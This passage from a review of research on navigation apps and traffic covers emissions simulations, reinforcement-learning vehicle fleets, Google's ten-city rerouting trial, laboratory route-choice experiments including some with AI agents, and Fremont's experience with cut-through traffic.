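| Bing Maps | 26.8% at 80%; 26.4% | 12.0% at 70%; 9.1% | 1.6% at 20%; −9.1% |
| Mapbox | 27.9% at 80%; 26.6% | 12.8% at 60%; 11.5% | 2.1% at 40%; −4.6% |
| TomTom fastest | 26.5% at 70%; 24.1% | 21.1% at 100% | 3.7% at 40%; −0.5% |
| TomTom shortest | 27.6% at 80%; 26.8% | 22.0% at 100% | 4.9% at 60%; 2.9% |
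| TomTom eco | 27.4% at 80%; 26.8% | 22.1% at 100% | 5.2% at 70%; 3.7% |

In Cornacchia and colleagues' simulations of Florence, additional adoption stops reducing emissions at about 60% to 80%, but the city still emits about a quarter less than it would with no navigation. Rome is the only city where full adoption of some services leaves emissions higher than no adoption. The paper says that the environmental benefits of most services vanish between 60% and 80% adoption, which is a stronger claim than its figures support.

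The difference seems to depend on whether the roads that received the diverted cars had spare capacity. In Florence, the services moved cars to an arterial road (a main through-road) that had been only moderately busy, and the savings levelled off as it filled. In Rome, they sent cars to a few major roads that were already crowded.

TomTom's eco-friendly option, which balances travel time against fuel use, did better than the other services in Rome and Milan, though it only narrowly beat TomTom's shortest option. But it had a threshold too. In Rome, its saving peaked at 70% adoption and then shrank by more than a quarter. The option recommends a route that should burn little fuel in typical traffic, and it recommends the same route to everyone making the same trip. Once enough drivers take that route, they slow each other down and burn more fuel than the calculation assumed.

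The researchers also built an artificial grid of ten by ten streets with identical speed limits. When all drivers had the same origin and destination, emissions kept falling as adoption grew, even though route diversity fell too. When they added a second stream of traffic at right angles to the first, the emissions savings levelled off because the fastest routes of both streams met in the middle of the grid.

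### Major roads in the simulations, side streets in the complaints

Highways and major arterial roads make up about 6% of the network in the three cities. As adoption rose from 0 to 100%, their share of emissions grew from 17.6% to 36.3% in Florence, from 9.9% to 26.4% in Milan, and from 26.0% to 33.7% in Rome. If Florence's total emissions fell by a quarter, emissions rose by about half on major roads and fell by about 40% on all other roads. The simulator's estimates of noise and particulate pollution followed CO₂ almost exactly, so the other roads as a group also became quieter.

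This appears to contradict residents' complaints that apps fill their streets with cars. It also contradicts the Los Angeles models in the previous section, where app users moved from highways to small roads.

One possible explanation is that the Italian study left out detours around jams. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic instead of live conditions. They did this because a real accident on the day of the request would have changed the routes without appearing in the simulation. The simulated drivers also kept to the recommended route regardless of traffic ahead, so a saturated arterial kept receiving cars when a real app would have started to send some of them elsewhere.

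Known cases of overrun streets often begin with a traffic jam. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, another version of the study by Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, mentions travellers in an Italian mountain area who followed Google Maps off a congested highway in October 2024 and got stuck in the villages. A simulation based on typical conditions cannot produce an event like that.

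*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane, 2022) models live rerouting over a day in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 19 million trips on about a million road links. Every vehicle starts on the route that would be fastest on empty roads. Vehicles with navigation check for delays at most once every five minutes. If the delay ahead exceeds both two minutes and 20% of the uncongested time, the software looks for another route, and the vehicle takes it if it saves more than two minutes and more than 20% of the remaining time. For example, a driver whose remaining trip would take 30 minutes on empty roads but will now take 40 would switch routes only to save more than eight minutes.

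Nearly 80% of the detours happened in the morning and evening rush hours, when the main roads are full and a study that leaves out detours is most likely to miss traffic on side streets. With 60% of vehicles able to reroute, 98% of those that rerouted did so only once. When the researchers raised the thresholds so that fewer vehicles left their routes, total delay went up, so these detours do help drivers.

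Yet detours around unexpected jams cannot be the whole explanation, because the Los Angeles models contain no accidents or roadworks either. They differ from the Italian study in what they assume about drivers without an app. In the Los Angeles models, these drivers prefer big roads or never leave the highway, so an app can do little except move traffic to smaller roads. In the Italian study, for each driver without an app, SUMO multiplies the travel time of every road segment by a random number between 1 and 5 and then picks the route that looks fastest.

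Suppose a main road takes 10 minutes, a side route takes 15, and each is a single segment. SUMO's rule would send about a quarter of drivers down the side route. With three such side routes, about half would leave the main road. An app that gives everyone the 10-minute route would then clear the side streets. The effect is weaker on routes with many segments, because the random errors partly cancel out, but a dense city has many side routes. The researchers also tried ranges of 1 to 3 and 1 to 7 and got consistent results. None of these ranges represents a driver who stays on the main road out of habit.

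The simulations may disagree largely because they make two different guesses about how people choose routes without navigation. Both kinds of driver exist, and records of the routes people take without an app would show which kind is more common in a given city. Until someone checks, the growing share of traffic on major roads is weaker evidence about side streets than it looks.

The simulations and the complaints could also both be right. Average traffic across 94% of the network can fall while a few streets get much busier. People notice a change in traffic more than a street's share of the total. An extra 500 cars an hour increases traffic by 12.5% on a road that carries 4,000, but multiplies it by 26 on a street that carries 20. Moving traffic to major roads doesn't remove the harm to residents, since people live beside those roads too.

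### Fleets that learn their own routes

A fleet of driverless cars could work out its own routes instead of copying a navigation app. It could do this by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, receives a score called a *reward* for each, and gradually favors the actions that scored well. A group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków has studied how such fleets would affect other drivers. In its simulations, which also use SUMO, human drivers first repeat the same commute for hundreds of days until their choices settle. Then some of them hand over their trips to autonomous vehicles, which begin to learn.

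*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) tested six objectives for autonomous vehicles in a simulation of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. The simulation started with 1,200 human drivers, each with three routes to choose from, and then replaced 377 of them with autonomous vehicles. The table gives the change in average travel time for four of the objectives, after the human drivers had also had time to adapt.

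| What each autonomous vehicle tries to do | Autonomous vehicles | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten its own trip and the average trip | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten the average trip only | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Lengthen human drivers' trips | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The selfish vehicles took over the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. Total travel time still fell slightly, but part of the fleet's gain came from slightly longer trips for human drivers.

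The vehicles set to benefit all drivers made traffic worse, probably because a single car can learn very little about its own choice from the average trip time. If a car's route delays others by 60 seconds in total, the average over 300 drivers rises by 0.2 seconds, a change that is lost among the effects of all the other cars trying out routes at the same time.

Learning can also fail when vehicles are trained to benefit only themselves or their own fleet. In *URB*, a benchmark for routing algorithms, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) converted 40% of simulated drivers to autonomous vehicles in St. Arnoult and Provins in France, and Ingolstadt in Germany. They trained four widely used learning algorithms for 6,000 simulated days each. Only one ever beat the human drivers' earlier times, and only in two of three runs in St. Arnoult, the smallest network. In all three places, the average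 travel time for all traffic was lower when every autonomous vehicle took the route that would be fastest on empty roads than with any of the four algorithms.

Human drivers' trips in St. Arnoult took about 3.25 minutes, compared with an average of 3.15 minutes for all drivers before the change. Some of this harm came from bad routing that did not benefit the fleet either. Better algorithms would presumably remove that harm, but not the harm caused by a fleet taking the best roads.

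### Counting the delay to others in the reward

The Kraków group's remedy is to add each vehicle's marginal external cost to its own travel time. The reward for vehicle *i* is

*r<sub>i</sub>* = −*e<sub>i</sub>* − *βm<sub>i</sub>*,

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is the vehicle's own travel time, *m<sub>i</sub>* is the delay it causes everyone else, and *β* sets how much that delay counts. To measure *m<sub>i</sub>*, the researchers run the day once with the vehicle and once without it. All other vehicles keep their routes and departure times, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is the difference in their total travel time.

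Suppose that without one car, the others' trips take 30,000 seconds in total. If the car takes route A, its own trip lasts 300 seconds and the others' take 30,060, so *m* is 60. If it takes route B, its trip lasts 304 seconds and the others' take 30,010, so *m* is 10. A selfish car picks A. With *β* at 0.1, route A scores −306 and route B −305, so the car picks B, which adds four seconds to its own trip and saves the others 50.

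This gives a car a much clearer signal than the average trip does, because the second run cancels out everything that the car did not cause. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) first tested the idea in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using two roads and 22 vehicles, ten of them autonomous. Everybody did best if all the cars took the shorter road. Selfish cars often failed to learn this, and the average autonomous trip took 62 to 66 seconds. With the extra term, it took 57 to 60 seconds. The example shows that the term speeds up learning, but it can't show whether the term settles conflicts of interest, because there were none on these two roads.

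They then tested the term in St. Arnoult, where what is best for each driver differs from what is best for all. The ten autonomous vehicles' travel time fell by 0.4%. Total travel time for all 111 vehicles fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, a change well within the variation between runs.

A year later, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test, which simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and let the autonomous ones learn for 10,000 days. When 40% of vehicles were autonomous and chose routes only to benefit their own trips, human drivers' travel times rose by 1.7% compared with the period before the fleet arrived. With the social term included (*β* = 0.1), they rose by 1.1%, so the term cut the increase by a little over a third. The average trip on this network took 4.2 minutes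 in the earlier benchmark, so human drivers lost only about four seconds per trip under selfish routing and just under three with the social term.

Psarou and colleagues also report that autonomous vehicles did slightly better when they took others into account, with trips 3.79% shorter than before instead of 3.74%. That difference is far too small to be meaningful, since results varied by about 0.7 points between the three repetitions. But it does suggest that the fleet can do less harm to others without making its own trips much longer. The reduction in harm to human drivers is better supported, because it was 0.6 points and the variation was about 0.2.

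Raising the weight to *β* = 0.2 gave human drivers another 0.1 points, but the fleet lost 1.3 points and traffic as a whole did slightly worse than under selfish routing. At *β* = 0.5, both the fleet and traffic as a whole did even worse.

This is surprising, because in theory the right weight is 1. At that weight, a car's score changes by exactly as much as total travel time does, as with the marginal-cost toll in the previous section. The human drivers in this simulation don't react to the fleet, so any single route switch that improves a car's score must also shorten total travel time. The problem is therefore probably in how the cars learn, not in the objective. Removing one car slightly changes when hundreds of others reach a junction, which adds noise to *m*, and a larger *β* amplifies the noise along with the signal. The cars may also settle on a poor pattern of routes that no single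 car can improve by switching.

The method requires a lot of computation because each autonomous vehicle needs its own extra simulation for every day of training. Training 414 vehicles over 10,000 days takes about 4.1 million extra simulations, for a network with barely a thousand vehicles. To reduce the computation, Psarou and colleagues applied the social term only to the 40% of autonomous vehicles whose choices affected total traffic most. This kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers and cut the extra simulations to about 2.4 million, including those used to identify the vehicles.

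The shortcut raises a fairness problem within the fleet. When only the most influential 10% of autonomous vehicles took account of others, their trips became slightly longer than before the fleet existed, while the rest of the fleet saved 4.2%. An operator that did this would be lengthening some passengers' trips to shorten everyone else's, and would have to decide whether to tell those passengers.

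### Compliance, demand and residents

All of these simulations assume that vehicles follow the routes they receive, which is reasonable for driverless cars but not for people. Chan and colleagues suggest that a lower adoption rate can stand in for partial compliance. This works only if drivers ignore advice at random. If they mostly refuse narrow or complicated streets, the simulations will overestimate traffic on those streets. Trials on live traffic, such as Google's in ten US cities, include drivers' actual responses to the advice.

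The simulations also keep the number of trips fixed, but if an app cut congestion in Florence enough to lower emissions by a quarter, some people would probably drive more.

Cornacchia and colleagues think their results underestimate the real effect, because apps learn from traffic that earlier recommendations have shaped, and this feedback loop could reinforce the concentration of traffic. The loop could also weaken the concentration if apps recommend other roads when an arterial is slow every morning. That would move some cars from the arterial to the streets around it.

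None of the rewards in the Kraków studies includes resident cost, so even if the learning worked perfectly, a larger *β* could send more cars past people's homes, as minimizing total delay did in the highway example. Adding a penalty for each home or school a car passes would be easy and would need no extra simulations, because the penalty depends only on the route. But its size, like the resident cost *k* in the previous section, would have to come from outside the traffic model.

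## What experiments on live traffic and in laboratories show

Simulation results depend on assumptions about how drivers choose routes, and experiments with real people replace some of those assumptions with observed behavior. Google ran a six-month trial in ten US cities, including Atlanta, Chicago, Los Angeles, Salt Lake City and Seattle. *Nature Cities* published it in 2026 as *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*, and Arora and Kreidieh describe it as the first large real-world study of its kind.

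### How Google changed its routes

In each city, the researchers picked roughly 100 road segments with recurring bottlenecks or very heavy traffic at peak times. On some days, the routing software added a penalty to every route through one of those segments. The penalty was used only to rank routes, and drivers were not charged. The modified search ranked alternatives higher if they had similar travel times and used similar types of road.

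If a driver's usual route takes 30 minutes and crosses a targeted segment with a one-minute penalty, the search treats it as a 31-minute route. It then recommends an alternative that takes 30.5 minutes but not one that takes 32. Google changed its recommendation on fewer than 2% of observed trips, presumably because most trips did not cross a targeted segment or had no alternative nearly as fast.

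The earlier example of a highway and a shortcut shows why so few diversions can help. At the user equilibrium, both routes take 25 minutes. Moving 80 of the 4,000 cars, or 2%, to the shortcut reduces the highway time to 24.6 minutes and raises the shortcut time to 25.4. Total travel time falls by 736 minutes, or 0.7%. Reaching the system optimum would take 500 diversions and save 2,500 minutes, so the first 16% of the diversions produce 29% of the saving. Later diversions save less and delay the diverted drivers more, so the gains from expanding Google's scheme would probably not grow in proportion to its size.

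### Why whole cities switched at once

Google switched whole cities because drivers share the road, which can make comparisons between individual drivers misleading. In the example, the 80 diverted drivers take 25.4 minutes and the drivers left on the highway take 24.6. Researchers who compared the two groups would conclude that the diversion adds 48 seconds per trip, although it saves time overall.

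Strict daily alternation in a switchback experiment also puts every weekday in both groups equally often over a long trial, because a week has an odd number of days. It prevents a gradual change, such as the start of the school holidays, from affecting only one group.

*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) examined the switchback design on internet links, where users also slow each other down. In data from a period when the researchers had changed nothing, a simple before-and-after comparison would have found false effects on most measures, while a switchback would have found none. But the main experiment lasted only five days. On roads, a switchback would underestimate the effect if drivers kept using a route they had learned the day before, because days with and without the change would look more alike.

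To analyze the results, Google used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects for all cities and hours together and lets each estimate draw on the others. In the simplest model of this kind, the estimate for one city is

*w* × (the city's own result) + (1 − *w*) × (the average of all cities), with *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²).

Here *τ* is how much the true effect varies between cities, and *σ* is the uncertainty in the city's own result. Suppose the average gain is 2%, *τ* is one percentage point, and a city with a *σ* of two points measures a 4% gain. Then *w* is 0.2 and the estimate for that city is 2.4%. Moving the estimate toward the average protects against reading too much into a chance result, but it can also make cities look more alike than they are.

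### What changed on the roads

Speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2%, which would cut about 12 seconds from a ten-minute drive, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5% to 1.0%. Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, puts the reduction in travel times at 0.7%. Across all affected segments, including the roads that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, which would cut about 13 seconds from an hour's drive. In the morning and afternoon peaks, speeds on these segments rose by 0.5%.

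The effects are small, but drivers who don't use Google Maps benefit too. Arora and Kreidieh also estimate that the change could save thousands of tons of CO₂ per city each year. That estimate is less certain than the speed results, because it extends the trial's result to a whole year and depends on people not driving more.

The trial shows that Google's usual routing sends more cars into the worst bottlenecks than is best for drivers as a whole. But it compares only two versions of the shared policy, so the 0.35% does not measure all the delay that Google Maps causes or prevents. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) used a traffic simulation of Salt Lake City and found that users of the existing Google Maps service save 1.7% of CO₂ emissions on average. The existing routing rule can benefit its users even if a different rule would benefit drivers more.

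Alexandre Bayen, who helped develop the Los Angeles models, proposed that apps deliberately spread drivers over different routes. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) reported the idea and noted that it would require rival companies to cooperate. Google responded that it was always working to give users the best directions. Bayen later collaborated on the ten-city trial, which shows that one large company can achieve some of the benefit alone.

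Competition may still limit how much a company can divert drivers, since they can switch to another app if theirs keeps sending them on slower routes. In the highway example, a company that never recommends a route more than one minute slower can divert 100 cars. That saves 900 minutes, or 36% of what the system optimum would save.

### The roads that gained traffic

In Atlanta, the modified routing moved cars away from the central highway and onto many more roads, mostly around the edge of the region. Each of those roads gained less traffic than the busiest segments had lost. This spreading of traffic is the reverse of the concentration in the Italian simulations. Arora and Kreidieh report that the outer roads kept their higher average speeds even with more cars.

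They report results for speeds, travel times, fuel and emissions, but not for noise, safety or pedestrians, and they give no separate figures for residential streets. A road that carries more cars can become louder and harder to cross even if speeds don't change.

The preference for similar types of road probably protected the quietest streets. If speeds stay the same, the sound energy from a road is roughly proportional to the number of cars. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 cars an hour on a highway move to five other roads, 100 to each. The highway becomes about 0.5 decibels quieter. Each of the other roads becomes about 0.4 decibels louder if it already carries 1,000 cars an hour, but nearly 5 decibels louder if it is a side street with 50.

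The drivers' gain could also be smaller than the residents' loss. In the highway example, the 80 diversions save drivers 736 minutes. If each diverted car harms residents as much as losing ten minutes harms a driver, residents lose the equivalent of 800 minutes. Google's restrictions might have ruled out a shortcut through residential streets, but people also live along larger roads.

### Did anyone agree to it?

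In a commentary on the conservative site RedState, *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, Smith (2026) objected that Google had put some drivers on slower routes without asking them. This objection is weaker because the alternatives had similar travel times and, as Roepel points out, users could still pick any route the app offered. But many drivers follow the first recommendation and would reasonably assume that the app chose it for their benefit.

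Whether a driver loses overall depends on who gets diverted. If the 80 diversions in the example were assigned to highway drivers at random each day, each driver would gain about 23 seconds a day on average. But a rule that selects trips with a close alternative will tend to select the same trips every time. A commuter with such a trip could lose time on every treatment day while others benefit.

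Arora and Kreidieh don't mention consulting city governments either. Cities have their own interest because they set the traffic signals and answer complaints on the roads that received the diverted cars. A city that counted traffic during those six months without knowing about the trial could have mistaken Google's switching for a real change in demand.

### New driving on freer roads

When roads get faster, some people drive instead of staying at home or taking a train, and others drive farther or at a different time. Economists call this *induced demand*. It adds traffic and partly reduces the time saved.

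Suppose the highway and the shortcut run at the system optimum, and every minute cut from the average trip attracts another 100 cars an hour. With a fixed number of trips, better routing saves the average driver 37.5 seconds. With induced demand, the saving settles at just under 30 seconds and 49 more cars an hour make the trip, about half of them on the shortcut. Existing drivers keep most of the benefit, and the new drivers gain too. But residents along the shortcut get some of the new traffic in addition to what the routing rule moved to their street.

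Induced demand, the extra driving that faster trips encourage, threatens the environmental benefit of Google's change more than it threatens the time saving. The change cut fuel consumption rates on the targeted segments by 0.5% to 1.0%, so an increase in driving of about the same percentage would cancel the fuel saving. If a 1% fall in travel time led to 0.6% more driving, the 0.7% fall would increase driving by about 0.4%, which would offset roughly half of the fuel saving.

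The switchback design can't detect induced demand, because people don't buy a car or give up the train when traffic is slightly lighter on alternate days. Any new trips the trial did attract over the six months would probably appear on both kinds of day, so the comparison would cancel them out. To measure induced demand, Google would have to leave the new rule in place in some cities for a year or more and compare them with cities without it.

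In the worst case, speeding up roads can make everyone's trip slower. If commuters switch from a metro to driving, the metro may run fewer trains, which pushes more people into cars until both driving and taking the metro are slower than before. Transport economists call this the Downs–Thomson paradox. A congestion charge can limit the new driving by deterring some of the trips that delays used to deter.

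### Six drivers and two routes

In a laboratory, researchers can change what drivers know and record every choice they make. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2026) tested whether seeing past traffic helps people spread out across routes. Noussair and Qiao (2025) give the full rules in *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency*. They put paid participants in China and the United States into 48 groups of six. In each period, each participant chose between a wide route, which cost each user one point per driver on it, and a narrow route, which cost two points per driver. Participants earned a random amount for arriving, minus the cost of their route, with 14 points worth one dollar.

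The best split is four drivers on the wide route and two on the narrow one, with each driver losing four points. This split is also an equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone would lose five or six. The experiment therefore tests whether people can coordinate, not whether they will accept a slower route to benefit others, as some of Google's diverted drivers did.

Each group played 40 periods under each of three conditions, in varying order. In one, drivers saw only their own earnings, from which they could tell little about traffic because of the random amount. In another, three of the six drivers also saw how many had taken each route, and in the third, all six did. The table gives the average cost per driver in the two conditions each group played first.

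| Who saw the traffic | First 10 periods | Last 10 periods | All 40 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
| Three of six | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Everyone | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Compared with giving drivers no information, informing everyone made traffic worse at first and better later. Both differences are statistically significant, but they nearly cancel out over all 40 periods. At first, the informed groups did slightly worse than if each driver had chosen at random, with a two-in-three chance of taking the wide route, which would give an average cost of 4.67. This happened because too many drivers switched at once to the route they had seen was cheaper. The swings became smaller with practice.

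The long-run benefit is less certain than the table suggests. It was clear in the 36 Chinese groups, but in the 12 US groups, informing everyone led in the end to only slightly better results than informing nobody, and slightly worse results than informing half. Noussair and Qiao also found that groups did much better without information when they played that condition last. These groups may have kept a good pattern of routes from the earlier rounds, so information could keep helping after people stop receiving it.

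Other experiments give mixed results. *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014) tested two routes whose conditions varied, and found that telling participants about the conditions before they set off raised travel costs. In Mak, Gisches and Rapoport's *Route vs. segment* (2015), players crossed a more complicated network, and some received traffic information along the way. Traffic settled quickly at the equilibrium whether or not players received this information.

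Drivers also don't always choose the faster route when they have travel time information. In *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* (2020), participants chose repeatedly between pairs of real routes over several days. Seeing past travel times made their choices more rational by 10% on average, by the study's measure. This is one reason to expect advice to have weaker effects on real traffic than in simulations where everyone follows it.

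### When every driver reasons alike

The closest laboratory test of a shared policy replaced some of the people with copies of one AI model. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment with two identical roads. Each road takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes when *n* of the *N* drivers choose it, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. Groups of 20 paid participants played 40 rounds. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times, and six saw a tip naming the less crowded road, with a warning that many others might switch to it.

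The human groups averaged about 62 minutes with either message, no better than if everyone had flipped a coin. But individuals did not choose at random. Some usually followed the tip, others usually avoided it, and these habits were stable. These differences may have kept traffic balanced across the roads.

In groups of 20 agents running the same GPT model, trips averaged 73 minutes when the agents were given the travel times and 96 minutes when they were given the tip and warning. In groups of 50, trips averaged 64 minutes with the tip alone and 95 minutes with the warning added. Nearly all the agents stayed on the crowded road because they expected the others to switch. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it had been the only one to switch.

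The result depends on the model. The warning added only three to five minutes for agents based on Claude and Gemini models, while agents based on a newer GPT model crowded onto one road even without the warning. The instructions also told every agent to think about how others might react, which may have encouraged the mistake. Navigation apps calculate routes and don't reason about other drivers in this way, so the results apply more to AI assistants that might choose routes for people.

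Giving agents different information shortened the average trip. It took 65 minutes when five of 20 agents received the warning and the rest saw only travel times, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did. An operator could similarly give different advice to drivers who make the same trip.

Ezaki and colleagues also mixed people and agents, using another 240 participants. With 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, because the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. In the Kraków simulations, human drivers lost out because a selfish fleet took the best routes. This experiment shows that a shared policy can also harm the people who follow it.

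### From a small group to a city

Drivers in laboratory experiments repeat one trip with the same few people, see the results immediately and can't choose to stay at home. One driver switching routes in a group of six moves a sixth of the traffic, but in a city it changes almost nothing.

If each of *N* drivers in the two-road game flips a coin to choose a road, the average trip takes 60 + 40/*N* minutes. Chance imbalances therefore add two minutes with 20 drivers, but less than a second with 4,000. A small experiment exaggerates the delay from uncoordinated individual choices, because most of those errors cancel out in a city. Errors from a shared policy don't cancel out, so if one rule sends every driver to the same road, the trip takes 100 minutes whether there are 20 drivers or 4,000.

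## What case records show about traffic on residential streets

Citywide averages can hide congestion on a single street. Newspapers look for such streets, and in *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) analyzed 90 news articles that blamed navigation technology for local problems.

The researchers searched a news database for English-language articles published from 2010 to 2023 and screened the first 1,000 results for each of three search terms. This produced 281 relevant articles, and looser searches added 52. After they removed duplicates, opinion columns and general overviews, 90 articles remained, including 50 from the UK and 29 from the United States. Two researchers developed the categories from a tenth of the articles, and one of them coded the rest. An article could fall into several categories.

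| Reported harm | Articles (of 90) |
|---|---|
| Congestion | 34 |
| Heavy trucks on unsuitable roads | 21 |
| Speeding, illegal turns and other offences | 16 |
| Worries about safety | 14 |
| Daily inconvenience, such as blocked driveways | 13 |
| Damage to roads, vehicles or property | 11 |
| Accidents | 9 |
| Noise and air pollution | 8 |

Some of these harms involve only one vehicle and one bad route. In 2022, for example, a truck got stuck on a railway crossing in East Farleigh, an English village, on a route that a navigation system had suggested. Congestion on a back street requires many drivers to follow the same advice, and 59 of the articles describe traffic that apps had moved onto residential streets or shortcuts.

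The most common responses were closing streets (10 articles), putting up signs (nine), lowering speed limits (seven) and banning turns (six). Some residents reported fake accidents to the apps. According to the articles, governments succeeded with 19 of the 26 measures they tried (73%), and residents with one of six. The paper gives 59% for governments because it divides 19 by all 32 attempts. But an article about one street can easily miss the cars that moved to the next one. In the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, Savino makes this point about drivers who report errors to the apps.

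### Why news articles can't show how common the harm is

The 90 articles come from an unknown number of affected streets, and newspapers don't choose which streets to cover at random. Suppose a region has 100 streets with extra noise from diverted traffic and four where a diverted driver has crashed. If local papers print one article about each street they cover, and they cover 2% of the noisy streets and half of those with crashes, they will print two articles about each harm. A reader who counted articles would conclude that the two harms were equally common. Noise comes last in the table but may be the most widespread harm there.

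The number of articles per year is also a poor measure of trends in traffic. It rose from one in 2013 to 14 in 2018 and was between seven and nine a year from 2020 to 2022. Traffic may have risen and fallen in the same way, or editors may have lost interest in the story. Schade and colleagues also note that Leonia, a New Jersey town that fined outsiders for using its streets as a shortcut, got so much coverage that it may have biased the sample.

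The sample is even less suited to measuring how much *cut-through traffic* comes from apps. Cut-through traffic consists of vehicles that use local streets without starting or ending their trip there. Schade and colleagues excluded many articles about it because the articles didn't mention navigation technology. This made sense for a study of apps, but it means the researchers selected every article in the sample for blaming navigation.

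Some of the evidence in the articles is also weaker than it looks. A Guardian article linked navigation apps in London to the finding that pedestrians are 17% more likely to be killed or seriously injured per mile driven on minor roads than on major ones. That figure compares two types of road, so it suggests that moving traffic onto minor roads is dangerous, but not that apps have moved it there.

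### Fremont, California

Fremont has one of the best-documented cases. The city has about 230,000 people and lies between the jobs of Silicon Valley and cheaper housing beyond the hills to the northeast. Commuters drive home on Interstate 680, which runs parallel to Mission Boulevard. When the freeway slows in the afternoon, apps send drivers along Mission Boulevard and nearby residential streets, then back onto the freeway. *Taming Traffic in Fremont*, a 2017 city newsletter, estimates that about 40% of the cars on one part of Mission Boulevard were just passing through.

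Individual drivers saved little time. *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse* (Olney, 2018) describes a test in which Google Maps offered a route through Fremont that would cut a 32-minute drive to 28 minutes. A year later, *Navigating through the politics of Fremont traffic* (ABC7 News, 2019) reported a saving of three minutes, although Google had told the city that it would not take drivers off the freeway to save less than five. Researchers at Berkeley told the station that the same shortcut would have saved ten minutes a decade earlier, before the apps, but saved about one minute by 2019.

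The advantage shrank, as the equilibrium model predicts when more drivers learn of a shortcut. The detours may still have helped drivers as a group, but the one-minute advantage doesn't measure that benefit, and residents had the traffic whether or not drivers benefited.

Rose-Margaret Itua, who taught at a college in Fremont, often needed 40 minutes to drive the mile to the freeway. Her son gave up piano because traffic kept her from picking him up from school on time. An elderly resident tried not to leave the house after 2 p.m. Wirtschafter (2017) reports both cases in *Driving apps like Waze are creating new traffic problems*. Shops also lost customers, because local people stayed away during the commute and the commuters didn't stop.

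Wirtschafter also found that a detour can slow down the drivers who don't take it. Waze sent cars off Mission Boulevard and back onto it through a side street, where the returning cars triggered a traffic light that stopped everyone on the boulevard. If, for example, the light normally gives the boulevard 90 seconds of green in every two minutes and the side street now takes 15 of them, the boulevard can carry a sixth fewer cars. When the boulevard is already full, its queue grows, which makes the detour look even better to the next driver who asks for a route.

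Waze told ABC7 that its app directs drivers away from congestion and doesn't send them all down one route. It said the root of the problem was too many cars, and recommended its own carpool service. Google replied that cities were free to add speed humps, change speed limits or install traffic lights, and that Google Maps would take these changes into account. This means the city has to protect a street by making it slower, usually for residents too.

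### Turn bans, red lights and displaced traffic

Fremont did roughly what Google suggested. From 2016 it banned turns at busy times in four neighborhoods, and police ticketed drivers who ignored the bans. It added stop signs on another popular shortcut. Electronic signs read, "Don't Trust Your Apps." The state also switched on traffic lights at freeway entrances to control the rate at which cars joined.

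The city of Fremont reported that cut-through traffic fell by 70% to 90% where it had banned turns. A resident near Starr Street, a former shortcut to the freeway, said there was now "barely any traffic", according to ABC7 News' *City of Fremont says traffic apps cluttering side streets*. But Hans Larsen, the city's public works director, told Government Technology that many commuters still left the freeway but now stayed on the main streets. The Associated Press reported in *Car navigation tech brings new twists and turns to driving* that other commuters ended up on even smaller side streets because the apps had found new shortcuts.

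The city then lengthened red lights on parts of Mission Boulevard so that the detour would no longer save time. Larsen said this cut traffic on the main streets by about half. It also slowed residents and businesses along the boulevard. Ackermann, Solomon and Schiesel (2020) interviewed city staff for *Cut-Through Traffic Mitigation Research* and found that people on streets that had never had cut-through traffic also faced longer trips. Some of these people wanted the boulevard returned to the way it was.

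All of these results are percentages without vehicle counts. The newsletter also reports a 33% improvement across part of the city, but describes it as a fall in congestion in one passage and a fall in traffic in another. These can differ, because a small drop in traffic can produce a much larger drop in delay. The measures also overlapped in time, so the 33% figure can't show which of them worked.

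Bellevue, near Seattle, had a similar result, with less sign that traffic had moved to other streets. When it banned afternoon turns on a shortcut through the Woodridge neighborhood, 75% to 80% fewer cars made the targeted left turn. The apps stopped recommending the route, and traffic fell on most streets in the neighborhood. Ackermann and colleagues warn that this may not work elsewhere, because Woodridge has few entrances. Fremont eventually concluded that it was pushing the problem from one neighborhood to another and turned to regional housing and transport.

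### Were the apps to blame?

Fremont had reasons for heavier traffic besides the apps. Larsen said the region had added 152,000 jobs in four years but only about 28,000 homes, so more people were commuting long distances through the city. The 40% estimate for Mission Boulevard doesn't show how much the apps contributed, because the city gives no comparable figure from before the apps.

The winter of 2017 was also unusually bad for commuters. The city lists ten disruptions between January 11 and February 28, including mudslides, a crash on Interstate 680 and days when the regional train canceled services. On the last of these days, repairs to a sinkhole closed all but one lane of the freeway. The apps sent commuters into Fremont, and the southern half of the city was gridlocked from early afternoon until late evening.

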